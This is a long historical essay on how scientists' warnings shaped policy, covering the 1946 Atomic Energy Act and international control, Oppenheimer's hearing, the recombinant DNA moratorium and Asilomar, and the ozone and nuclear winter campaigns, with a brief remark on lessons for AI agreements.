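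Groves fought the McMahon Bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he thought it had weak security and too small a military presence, and he wanted the military to hold the weapons. He also argued that part-time positions on the commission would attract more distinguished people.

Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic information. Over the following months, Congress gave back some of what the Army had lost:

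- A Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy Departments, could follow the commission's military work and object to it.
- An officer had to head the commission's division for military applications.
- The president could order the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces.
- All data on making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material became "restricted" from the moment somebody generated it, unless the commission released it. For disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States, a court could impose the death penalty.

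The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

The law that passed was harsher on secrecy than the bill the scientists had defeated. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, last-minute changes thwarted some of their goals, but the Act did establish civilian control. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington to lobby, told a reporter that the revised bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. His assessment seems about right, and it carries some weight because he had good reason to call the result a victory.

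The civilian agency lasted for almost three decades, but in that time it lost custody of most nuclear weapons. Under Truman the commission held nearly the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military obtained custody of almost every weapon, although using one still required the president's authority. The pressure for secrecy and loyalty also continued, and fewer scientists resisted it. In 1949 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, tried to award fellowships for non-secret research on merit, without regard to politics. Two congressional committees attacked him, and he backed down. FAS (1949), the federation's newsletter, compared the dispute in importance to the fight for the McMahon bill, but complained that Lilienthal had received virtually no support from scientists.

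### How much of this was the scientists' doing

Garisto credits the physicists with shaping the next half-century of science in government. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Jessica Wang's history, likewise says the federation significantly influenced the fight for a civilian agency. The order of events fits these accounts. In early October, the president, the War Department and the most famous scientists all wanted the bill passed immediately. The protests came next, then the extra hearing, and Truman dropped the bill a few weeks later.

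Other people also had their own reasons to stop the bill. John Snyder, who ran the White House office for converting the economy to peace, gave Truman a critical analysis of it. His office included a lawyer, James Newman, who went on to write much of McMahon's draft. Any president's staff would dislike a commission that the president could barely control, whatever physicists thought. The War Department may also have offended other agencies by going around them, but accounts conflict. The National WWII Museum says that the Budget Bureau and other departments never approved the bill before it went to Congress, while Atomic Archive says that the affected agencies did.

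The Senate first argued over who would handle atomic energy. Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, wanted a joint committee of both houses but failed to get one. McMahon, an ambitious newcomer, won approval for a Senate committee instead and gained control of a major new issue. He needed a bill of his own, and the scientists were looking for a senator to sponsor one. McMahon came at least as close as Szilard to John Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur.

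The scientists' most likely contribution was to delay the bill. It was moving quickly in October but was in trouble by November, and it is hard to see who else would have demanded more hearings so soon. Without that delay, Congress would probably have passed some version of it that autumn, before Snyder's objections could have much effect. The scientists had much less influence over the bill that replaced it. They could supply McMahon with experts and allies, but one spy scandal changed the secrecy clauses more than months of lobbying had.

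### International control

Most of the campaigners cared more about an agreement with the Soviet Union than about who ran the laboratories at home. Their public campaign did not put this idea on the government's agenda. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control from July 1944 to June 1946. The first two, from Bohr and then from Bush and Conant, date from 1944, when almost nobody outside the project knew about the bomb. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to approach the Soviet Union through the United Nations. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow the next month, the Soviets placed atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

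Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee working out an American position, and Lilienthal led its five consultants, including Oppenheimer. The consultants' plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer did most to shape it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. The consultants doubted that inspectors could catch a country cheating if it was free to run its own uranium mines and reactors. They proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all fissile material and carry out the dangerous work itself. A country that seized a mine or a plant would then give other countries an obvious warning.

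Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. Under the version he presented on 14 June 1946, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. During the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

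A gentler proposal than Baruch's would probably have failed too, although scientists later blamed his terms, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and his spies had already supplied much of the design. The scientists' forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, within the few years that Franck's committee had predicted and close to the three or four that Bush and Conant had given, and the arms race the scientists feared followed.

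Here the scientists had the same credibility as in the fight over the McMahon bill, which took place in the same months, and their most eminent colleagues now supported them. The American government even adopted their plan as policy, in altered form. They failed because the plan also needed the agreement of a foreign government, which no American campaign could influence. The comparison is imperfect, since a treaty is always harder to get than a statute. But for anyone hoping that warnings will produce an international agreement on AI, this failure is more relevant than the McMahon fight.

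### What Oppenheimer lost, and why

Oppenheimer was never a leader of the public campaign. In 1945 he supported using the bomb and then accepted the May-Johnson bill, and he worked on international control as a government consultant. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, after the Soviet test, the committee secretly advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it in January 1950.

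In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, which he needed to see secret material and advise on weapons. By then the commission's chairman was Lewis Strauss, who supported the hydrogen bomb and had clashed with Oppenheimer repeatedly. Most of the charges concerned communist friends, relatives and causes from before and during the war. The most damaging charge concerned a false story he had told security officers in 1943, partly to protect a friend, about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. He admitted at the hearing that he had invented the story. The final charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

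A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. The physicist Charles Lauritsen testified that being a communist in 1935 was very different from being one in 1954 (Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the commission voted four to one to uphold the result. Its majority cited his associations and defects of character, and said that he had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb.

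Isidor Rabi, who sat on the same advisory committee, had gone further than Oppenheimer and signed a statement that called the hydrogen bomb evil. He had no communist past, and he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman, so opposing the weapon was not enough to ruin an adviser. Oppenheimer's associations were not enough either, because the commission, with Strauss among its members, had reviewed much the same file in 1947 and cleared him. Between the two reviews, the country had become far more afraid of communists, and Oppenheimer had made enemies over weapons policy. Public advocacy had little to do with his removal. Most likely his advice gave powerful officials a reason to remove him, and his past, including the lie, gave them grounds they could defend.

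Scientists who campaigned in public risked political attack. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon, McMahon's former adviser, one of the weakest links in atomic security, and he spent years defending himself. The government also used loyalty oaths, FBI investigations and visa refusals against scientists in general, so it is hard to tell how much of Condon's trouble came from his campaigning.

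Oppenheimer's hearing ended his access to government secrets but did not destroy his reputation among physicists. Many of them shunned Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief promoter, who had testified against him. In 1963 the commission gave Oppenheimer its Fermi Award but did not restore his clearance, and he died in 1967. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision in December 2022, finding that the commission had broken its own rules. For example, the FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's counsel had used secret files that the defence could not see. Her order corrected an unfair procedure but did not settle how a fair board would have judged his 1943 lie.

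## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1973 to 1980

In 1973 and 1974, molecular biologists warned about recombinant DNA, a laboratory technique that had not harmed anyone, and offered to stop some of their own work with it. The atomic scientists had campaigned only after Hiroshima showed what their invention could do. The biologists' warnings led to rules within two years, and to a public argument that many of them came to regret.

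### What the researchers feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In 1972, biologists in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends attach to any DNA cut with the same enzyme. Researchers could now join a gene from an animal or a virus to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. If they put the plasmid into a bacterium, the foreign gene multiplied along with its host.

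The usual host was *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Researchers feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or genes from a tumour virus. This was more worrying because many newcomers to the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and some laboratories still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube by mouth.

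Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had faced this objection in 1971, when he was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to warn him that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg asked other colleagues, postponed that part of the work, and got Pollack to help him organise a meeting on tumour viruses.

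### The voluntary halt

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids with resistance to different antibiotics. The next morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. Singer and Söll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote to the Academy's president that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

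The Academy gave the task to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

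Some scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt. The signatories were easy to believe because they were arguing against their own interest. Boyer and Cohen had developed the technique they were asking others to limit their use of, and Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. The signatories also acknowledged in the letter that some worthwhile research might be delayed or never done.

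The request was also fairly easy to grant. It covered two types of experiment, and scientists would not fall behind their rivals if everyone stopped. Most importantly, only a few hundred colleagues had to act, and they could judge the argument for themselves, so the signatories did not need to persuade a legislature or the public.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The scientists spent most of three days presenting research and arguing over draft rules. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold researchers liable for accidents, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might be put in charge of the rules. According to Fredrickson,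 the panel made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight. At noon Berg called for a show of hands, although Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. One participant counted about four people voting against, including Cohen, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The next day, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

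The advocates almost certainly influenced this decision. They had asked for the committee, and it adopted their text within a day. Donald Fredrickson, who became the director of NIH later that year, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he had barely heard of the enzymes used to cut DNA when he took the job. Without the advocates, probably no one in government would have written such rules in 1975. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up a working party in response to the same letter.

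### Matching containment to estimated risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk, and wanted scientists to revise the levels as they learned more. They also wanted researchers to put off a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs.

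On 23 June 1976 NIH issued guidelines and noted in its announcement that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH 1976). For each permitted type of experiment, the guidelines specified a level of physical containment (P), to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment (EK), to make them unlikely to survive outside it.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
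| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
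| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have checked by feeding it to animals |

The two kinds of protection reinforced each other. If a technician spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten would be expected to survive, and a P3 laboratory would make those ten less likely to escape. But the estimates of risk were weak, because hardly anybody had data on how dangerous the experiments were.

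At first the guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded, but the guidelines were not law (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A company paying for its own research could ignore them, while an agency could discipline scientists who took its money.

### The hearings in Cambridge

Fredrickson remembered the press reports from Asilomar as "generally laudatory, respectful", whereas Time's *Doomsday* described a sudden spate of scare headlines in newspapers that had paid little attention before. Both may be right, because the journalists who attended the conference understood the subject better than most headline writers did. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research, a single local article mattered more than this coverage. The article, an exposé in a weekly newspaper,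 helped prompt the city council to hold hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, according to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). After the second hearing, the council voted five to four for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a citizens' review board. The city manager chose residents with no stake in the research rather than a mix of supporters and opponents. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. According to Cambridge Day, none had done biological research.

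The board heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law and created a local committee to oversee the work. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

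The halt had lasted much longer than three months by then, which hurt the laboratories. But the board did not panic, though some scientists had feared that ordinary people would. Given time and witnesses from both sides, its members reached nearly the same conclusion as the government's experts, despite having no background in the subject. Unlike NIH's rules, the city's also covered everyone in Cambridge, including companies.

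### The bills of 1977

In March 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter called some form of federal law almost certain. Legislators introduced twelve bills in that Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy's, a rewrite of a milder administration draft, was the most ambitious. It would have set up a national commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists.

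Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many scientists had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules. One of their main reasons was to stop cities and states from adopting stricter ones. They turned against the bills when they saw the penalties and how much authority lay people would have. Norton Zinder, a signatory of the 1974 letter, warned senators that past attempts by church or state to control intellectual work had ended badly.

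No bill passed. Fredrickson links the senators' loss of interest to the scientists' appeals, and the timing fits. Berg (1977) wrote to his fellow signatory Daniel Nathans on 13 September that he had just heard Kennedy was withdrawing his bill. The signatories were still arguing over drafts of a joint statement against legislation, and Zinder wanted to wait, so their statement came too late to explain Kennedy's decision. However, other scientists and their organisations had been lobbying for months.

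Lobbying was probably not the only reason Congress passed no law. Supporters of a law disagreed about whether it should override local rules, and new evidence was making the research look safer. The scientists also had the easier task in 1977, since a bill fails if Congress does nothing. The moratorium they called for in 1974 had not required a law either.

### The critics and the dissenters

The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Apart from a few lawyers and the press, they invited people for their scientific expertise. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that the public had to take part in decisions and that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it at the conference.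 Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

The narrow agenda helped the meeting reach agreement in four days. A debate about weapons and human genetics could easily have ended without any safety rules. But the narrow agenda also meant that the people who wanted to do the experiments decided which questions mattered. Their willingness to accept restrictions was good evidence that they were sincere about the danger, but it gave them no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, accepted part of this criticism by putting biological weapons on the programme and inviting ethicists and others from outside the laboratory.

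Scientists who wanted more caution fared differently depending on whether they were insiders. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, refused in 1971 to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, by then the head of a major laboratory, told him how he could be forced to hand over the viruses. NIH later adopted Lewis's precautions. At Asilomar, Lewis alone wrote a minority report, which asked colleagues to wait for safer carrier organisms before putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria. A day later his working group endorsed biological as well as physical containment. Outside critics got less of a hearing, and in 1979 Berg wrote of "demagogic scientists" who would rather manipulate the issues than understand them.

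### Was the warning excessive?

Watson was the first signatory to change his mind. On the second day of Asilomar, seven months after his name appeared on the letter, he called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed. Berg's *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation*, which Nathans edited, described the signatories' earlier fears as exaggerated and unwarranted. Berg (1979) told a senator that society now had more to fear from government intrusion into research than from recombinant DNA.

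These reversals deserve more scrutiny than the original warning did, because they suited the scientists' interests. The signatories wanted fewer forms and faster experiments, and Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But experts on infectious disease, who had less to gain, largely agreed with them. They thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by adding a piece of foreign DNA. From 2 January 1979, NIH exempted many experiments from its guidelines and reduced the containment required for others.

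Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists should have consulted such experts much earlier. The signatories were experts in making the new molecules, but judging whether an altered bacterium could spread among people required a different discipline. Two British specialists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. Some of the alarm was therefore avoidable, and audiences had trusted eminent scientists on a subject that was partly outside their expertise.

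The clean safety record was weaker evidence than it looked. Berg's draft counted more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. If each had carried an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm would have been 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the record alone could not exclude a risk that most people would find alarming. Researchers had also done much of this work under containment, which may have prevented accidents. Knowledge of how K-12 behaves, rather than the safety record, justified relaxing the rules, but it does not make it safe to put a toxin gene into a bacterium that thrives in people.

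The signatories of the letter did not forecast an event. They asked for a pause to allow time to find out how great the danger was, and participants at the conference planned from the outset to loosen the rules if it proved smaller than feared. The later relaxation therefore does not show that the letter was a mistake. The pause was short, but it led to years of committees and paperwork, which Berg in 1979 called "nightmarish". He later suggested that the early caution had helped the technology succeed.

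## Sherwood Rowland on the ozone layer and Carl Sagan on nuclear winter

In June 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation that some very common industrial chemicals would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from the sun's ultraviolet light. Their finding threatened other people's business, whereas Paul Berg's letter on recombinant DNA, published a month later, threatened his own research. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could freeze much of the planet after a nuclear war. Both Rowland and Sagan campaigned on the results of atmospheric models before anyone had observed the harm. Measurements proved Rowland right in little more than a decade, but scientists still disagree about how far Sagan was right.

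### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foam and solvents. They were popular partly because they hardly react with anything. In 1972 Rowland learned that the British scientist James Lovelock had found about as much CFC in the air as the industry had ever produced. Nothing seemed to be removing the gas, and Rowland wanted to know where it would end up. Both he and Molina were new to atmospheric chemistry. *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022) describes a career that ranged from hot atom chemistry to the analysis of human breath.

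The two chemists concluded that CFCs drift slowly upwards until, some 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then pulls that atom off the chlorine, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before the process ends.

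Rowland and Molina estimated that CFCs last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. If emissions continued at the rate of the early 1970s, the concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Assuming an average lifetime of 100 years, about 61% of the gas would still be in the air 50 years after emissions stopped. This was the best argument for acting on a calculation alone, because anyone who waited to observe ozone loss would have to live with it for decades.

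### Rowland's campaign and its cost

Few people noticed the paper until September 1974, when the two chemists held a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, Rowland said that 10% of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. At the time, scientists expected a 5% loss to cause 8,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Rowland called for a ban on CFCs and repeated the call for more than a decade to reporters, Congress and half a dozen state legislatures.

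The chemical industry's association and Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called the theory "purely speculative". Senator Dale Bumpers, who held hearings on ozone in 1975 and 1976, recalled that the industry tried to make Rowland look like an oddball. In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, accused Rowland and Molina of being KGB agents, according to an obituary quoted by the Environmental Defense Fund.

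Other scientists also distanced themselves from Rowland. New Statesman (2012) reports that hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and that industry groups did not invite him for twelve years. Lovelock, whose measurements had prompted the research, thought Rowland was going too far and asked for a "bit of British caution". But Rowland kept his post, his federal grants and much of his standing. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, in the middle of the campaign, and he won several of the country's main chemistry prizes over the next decade.

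Rowland's main loss was access. After 1978 the organisers of government and industry panels seldom invited him, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency said that people had pressed the agency to leave him out or to invite an industry scientist as a counterweight. In March 1988, when new measurements had already vindicated him, a television reporter invited him to join a discussion and then dropped him after Du Pont's spokesman questioned the balance of the panel. The spokesman had suggested Robert Watson as a "true, objective scientist", and Watson got the seat. Watson had just chaired a NASA panel on ozone of which Rowland was a member, so the spokesman can hardly have been objecting to Rowland's science. The experiments on advocacy and credibility could not have detected this kind of loss, because they mostly measured what ordinary readers thought of a scientist, not whether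 organisers stopped inviting one.

Some of the hostility may have been personal. An industry consultant called Rowland impatient and very sarcastic, and at one meeting Rowland dismissed a rival explanation of ozone loss as "the tooth fairy theory". Kevin Fay, who ran the CFC industry's lobby, argued that advocacy makes people ask whether a scientist's judgment is still neutral. The question is fair, but the lobby's members sold CFCs and had at least as much reason to be biased.

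### From a spray-can ban to a treaty

In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone attributable to them. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences had backed the theory, and Rowland had made it widely known. It also helped that companies could easily switch to other propellants or sell pumps and roll-on sticks instead. Britain and France did not ban CFC sprays in the 1970s, though their officials could read the same papers, so the science alone was not enough to bring about a ban. Rowland's campaign probably made a real difference, though it is impossible to say how much.

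The ban sharply reduced the largest single use of CFCs, but growth in other uses kept total production nearly as high. In 1976 American manufacturers produced 750 million pounds of CFCs, and 55% went into sprays. In the late 1980s they still produced more than 700 million pounds, but only 4% went into sprays. Sales for other purposes, such as car air conditioners, insulation and cleaning electronics, had roughly doubled. There was no equally cheap substitute for CFCs in these uses, and around 1980 Du Pont cut back its search for one because it no longer expected much regulation.

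The official estimates of ozone loss also fell overall. In 1976 the academy's best guess was that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. As chemists measured the reactions involved more accurately, the figure rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A legislator following these reports might reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking. Rowland kept campaigning through those years, and Congress passed no further restrictions.

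In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but not to cut anything. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station was about 40% lower than in earlier decades. No model had predicted this, because the models covered only reactions between gases, and the decisive reactions over Antarctica take place on the surfaces of cloud particles. Rowland and Molina had pointed out in 1974 that almost nothing was known about such reactions.

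In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and American researchers were flying instruments through it at the time. Manufacturers' interests had changed by then. In 1986 the American industry's lobby accepted the idea of an international limit. Du Pont thought it could bring substitutes to market within several years if regulation made customers willing to pay for them, and American companies preferred a treaty to a law that bound only them.

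Du Pont still did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, when a NASA report showed that ozone above the United States had fallen by 2.3% between 1969 and 1987, and by up to 6.2% in winter. These measurements persuaded the company within days, after Rowland's warnings had failed to do so for 14 years. Later amendments to the Montreal Protocol replaced its planned halving of CFCs with a near-complete phase-out.

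The three causes can be partly separated because they did not all change at once. Advocacy was strong throughout, including the seven years after 1978 when little happened, so it can't explain the treaty's timing. Substitutes determined which uses ended first, and the hole gave governments a reason to hurry. But if Rowland and Molina had not published, or if nobody had taken their work seriously enough to fund research, scientists would have had far more trouble explaining the hole in 1985. Someone else might have found the mechanism within a few years, since other chemists were already studying chlorine in the stratosphere.

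In 1995 Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist. The committee said the danger had proved greater than they had predicted, according to KUNC's *F. Sherwood Rowland, Who Warned Of Thinning Ozone, Has Died* (2012). Rowland's forecast of a 10% loss in 50 years can never be fairly tested, because governments changed the emissions it assumed. His critics could not use that against him, since measurements had confirmed the chemistry.

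### Sagan's announcement

Crutzen also helped start the research on nuclear winter when he and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that fires in a nuclear war would fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then calculated how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. They used models first designed to study global warming, according to The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016).

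In their account, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and large fires carry black soot high into the air. The soot absorbs sunlight, which cools the ground below and warms the air around the soot. The warmed air rises and carries the soot above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. TTAPS estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few percent of normal and lower inland temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the arsenals, might cause months of frost if all of it fell on cities.

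These results depend heavily on the amount of soot. If a layer of soot lets through 14% of direct sunlight, twice as much soot would let through 14% of that 14%, or about 2%, while half as much would let through 37%. A moderate mistake about how cities burn could therefore change the prediction from a gloomy summer to near darkness, or the reverse. The TTAPS model also represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or seasons, and left out the warmth that oceans would supply.

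The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983, but Sagan had already told the public about nuclear winter on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. The Independent Institute, which is critical of Sagan, reports that the magazine claimed 50 million readers. A conference on the subject opened in Washington on 31 October, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that its organisers had hired a public relations firm in April. Sagan also drew political conclusions at once. He argued in the *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence could require, and in *Foreign Affairs* (1983), a journal read by officials, he called for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size.

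Sagan's paper on nuclear winter had been through expert review when he announced its conclusion. *Science* had accepted it for publication, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Still, most scientists heard the conclusion almost eight weeks before they could check the calculation, whereas Rowland had published his paper three months before his press conference. The early announcement brought Sagan a great deal of attention, but it also let opponents describe the research as a campaign.

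It also tied the theory to one famous person. The Center for Inquiry (2007) notes that Sagan usually left the details to his co-authors and that his name came last on the paper. Even so, attacking Sagan became an easy way to attack a result to which four other scientists had contributed at least as much.

### Critics and lower estimates

Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's main promoter, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but said too much was uncertain to know. According to Portside (2024), scientists at Teller's own institution, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in a 1983 internal study that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C. That study is good evidence that Sagan's politics did not produce the TTAPS numbers, since the people who designed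 American warheads had no wish to discredit those weapons.

In December 1984 NBC told viewers that a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with Sagan. But the academy found the theory only plausible and could not confidently quantify the long-term effects, according to *Nuclear Winter*, a 1986 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The most damaging revision came from climate scientists who took the danger seriously. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model with winds, oceans, rain and seasons. They estimated that a summer war would cool the northern continents by roughly 10 to 15°C, for a shorter time than TTAPS had calculated. They concluded that human extinction was very unlikely and that there was no sharp threshold above which a war would cause a nuclear winter. People called their version "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider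 did not find the result reassuring, because cooling of that size in the growing season could still ruin harvests far from the war. Their findings mainly weakened Sagan's policy argument, which relied on the threshold.

Sagan damaged his credibility in January 1991, when he warned that smoke from Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi troops then set more than 600 wells on fire. The smoke blocked out the sun near the fires and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but very little reached the stratosphere, and South Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print.

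Unlike nuclear winter itself, this prediction named a place and a season, so everyone could see that it was wrong. It was a weak test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate oil fires do not behave like one firestorm in a city, and the smoke never rose high enough to show what soot does in the stratosphere. But Sagan had made the comparison himself, so his critics were entitled to use it.

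In the early 1990s the National Academy of Sciences refused Sagan membership. According to Skeptic, the astronomers voted for him, but members from other fields, notably particle physicists, objected. Some disliked his public persona or called him arrogant, and others said his research was not good enough. He had presented a very popular television series, and envy seems to have mattered at least as much as his politics, although people often cite the vote as a punishment for nuclear winter. The same academy had elected Rowland while he was calling for a ban on CFCs. In 1994 it gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal, an award for using science for the public good.

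### What the superpowers did

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter, and federal agencies spent about $3.5 million on research in fiscal year 1985 and planned to spend $5.5 million the next year. In February 1985 President Reagan said that "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that nobody would win a nuclear war, according to Retro Report. He also called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive.

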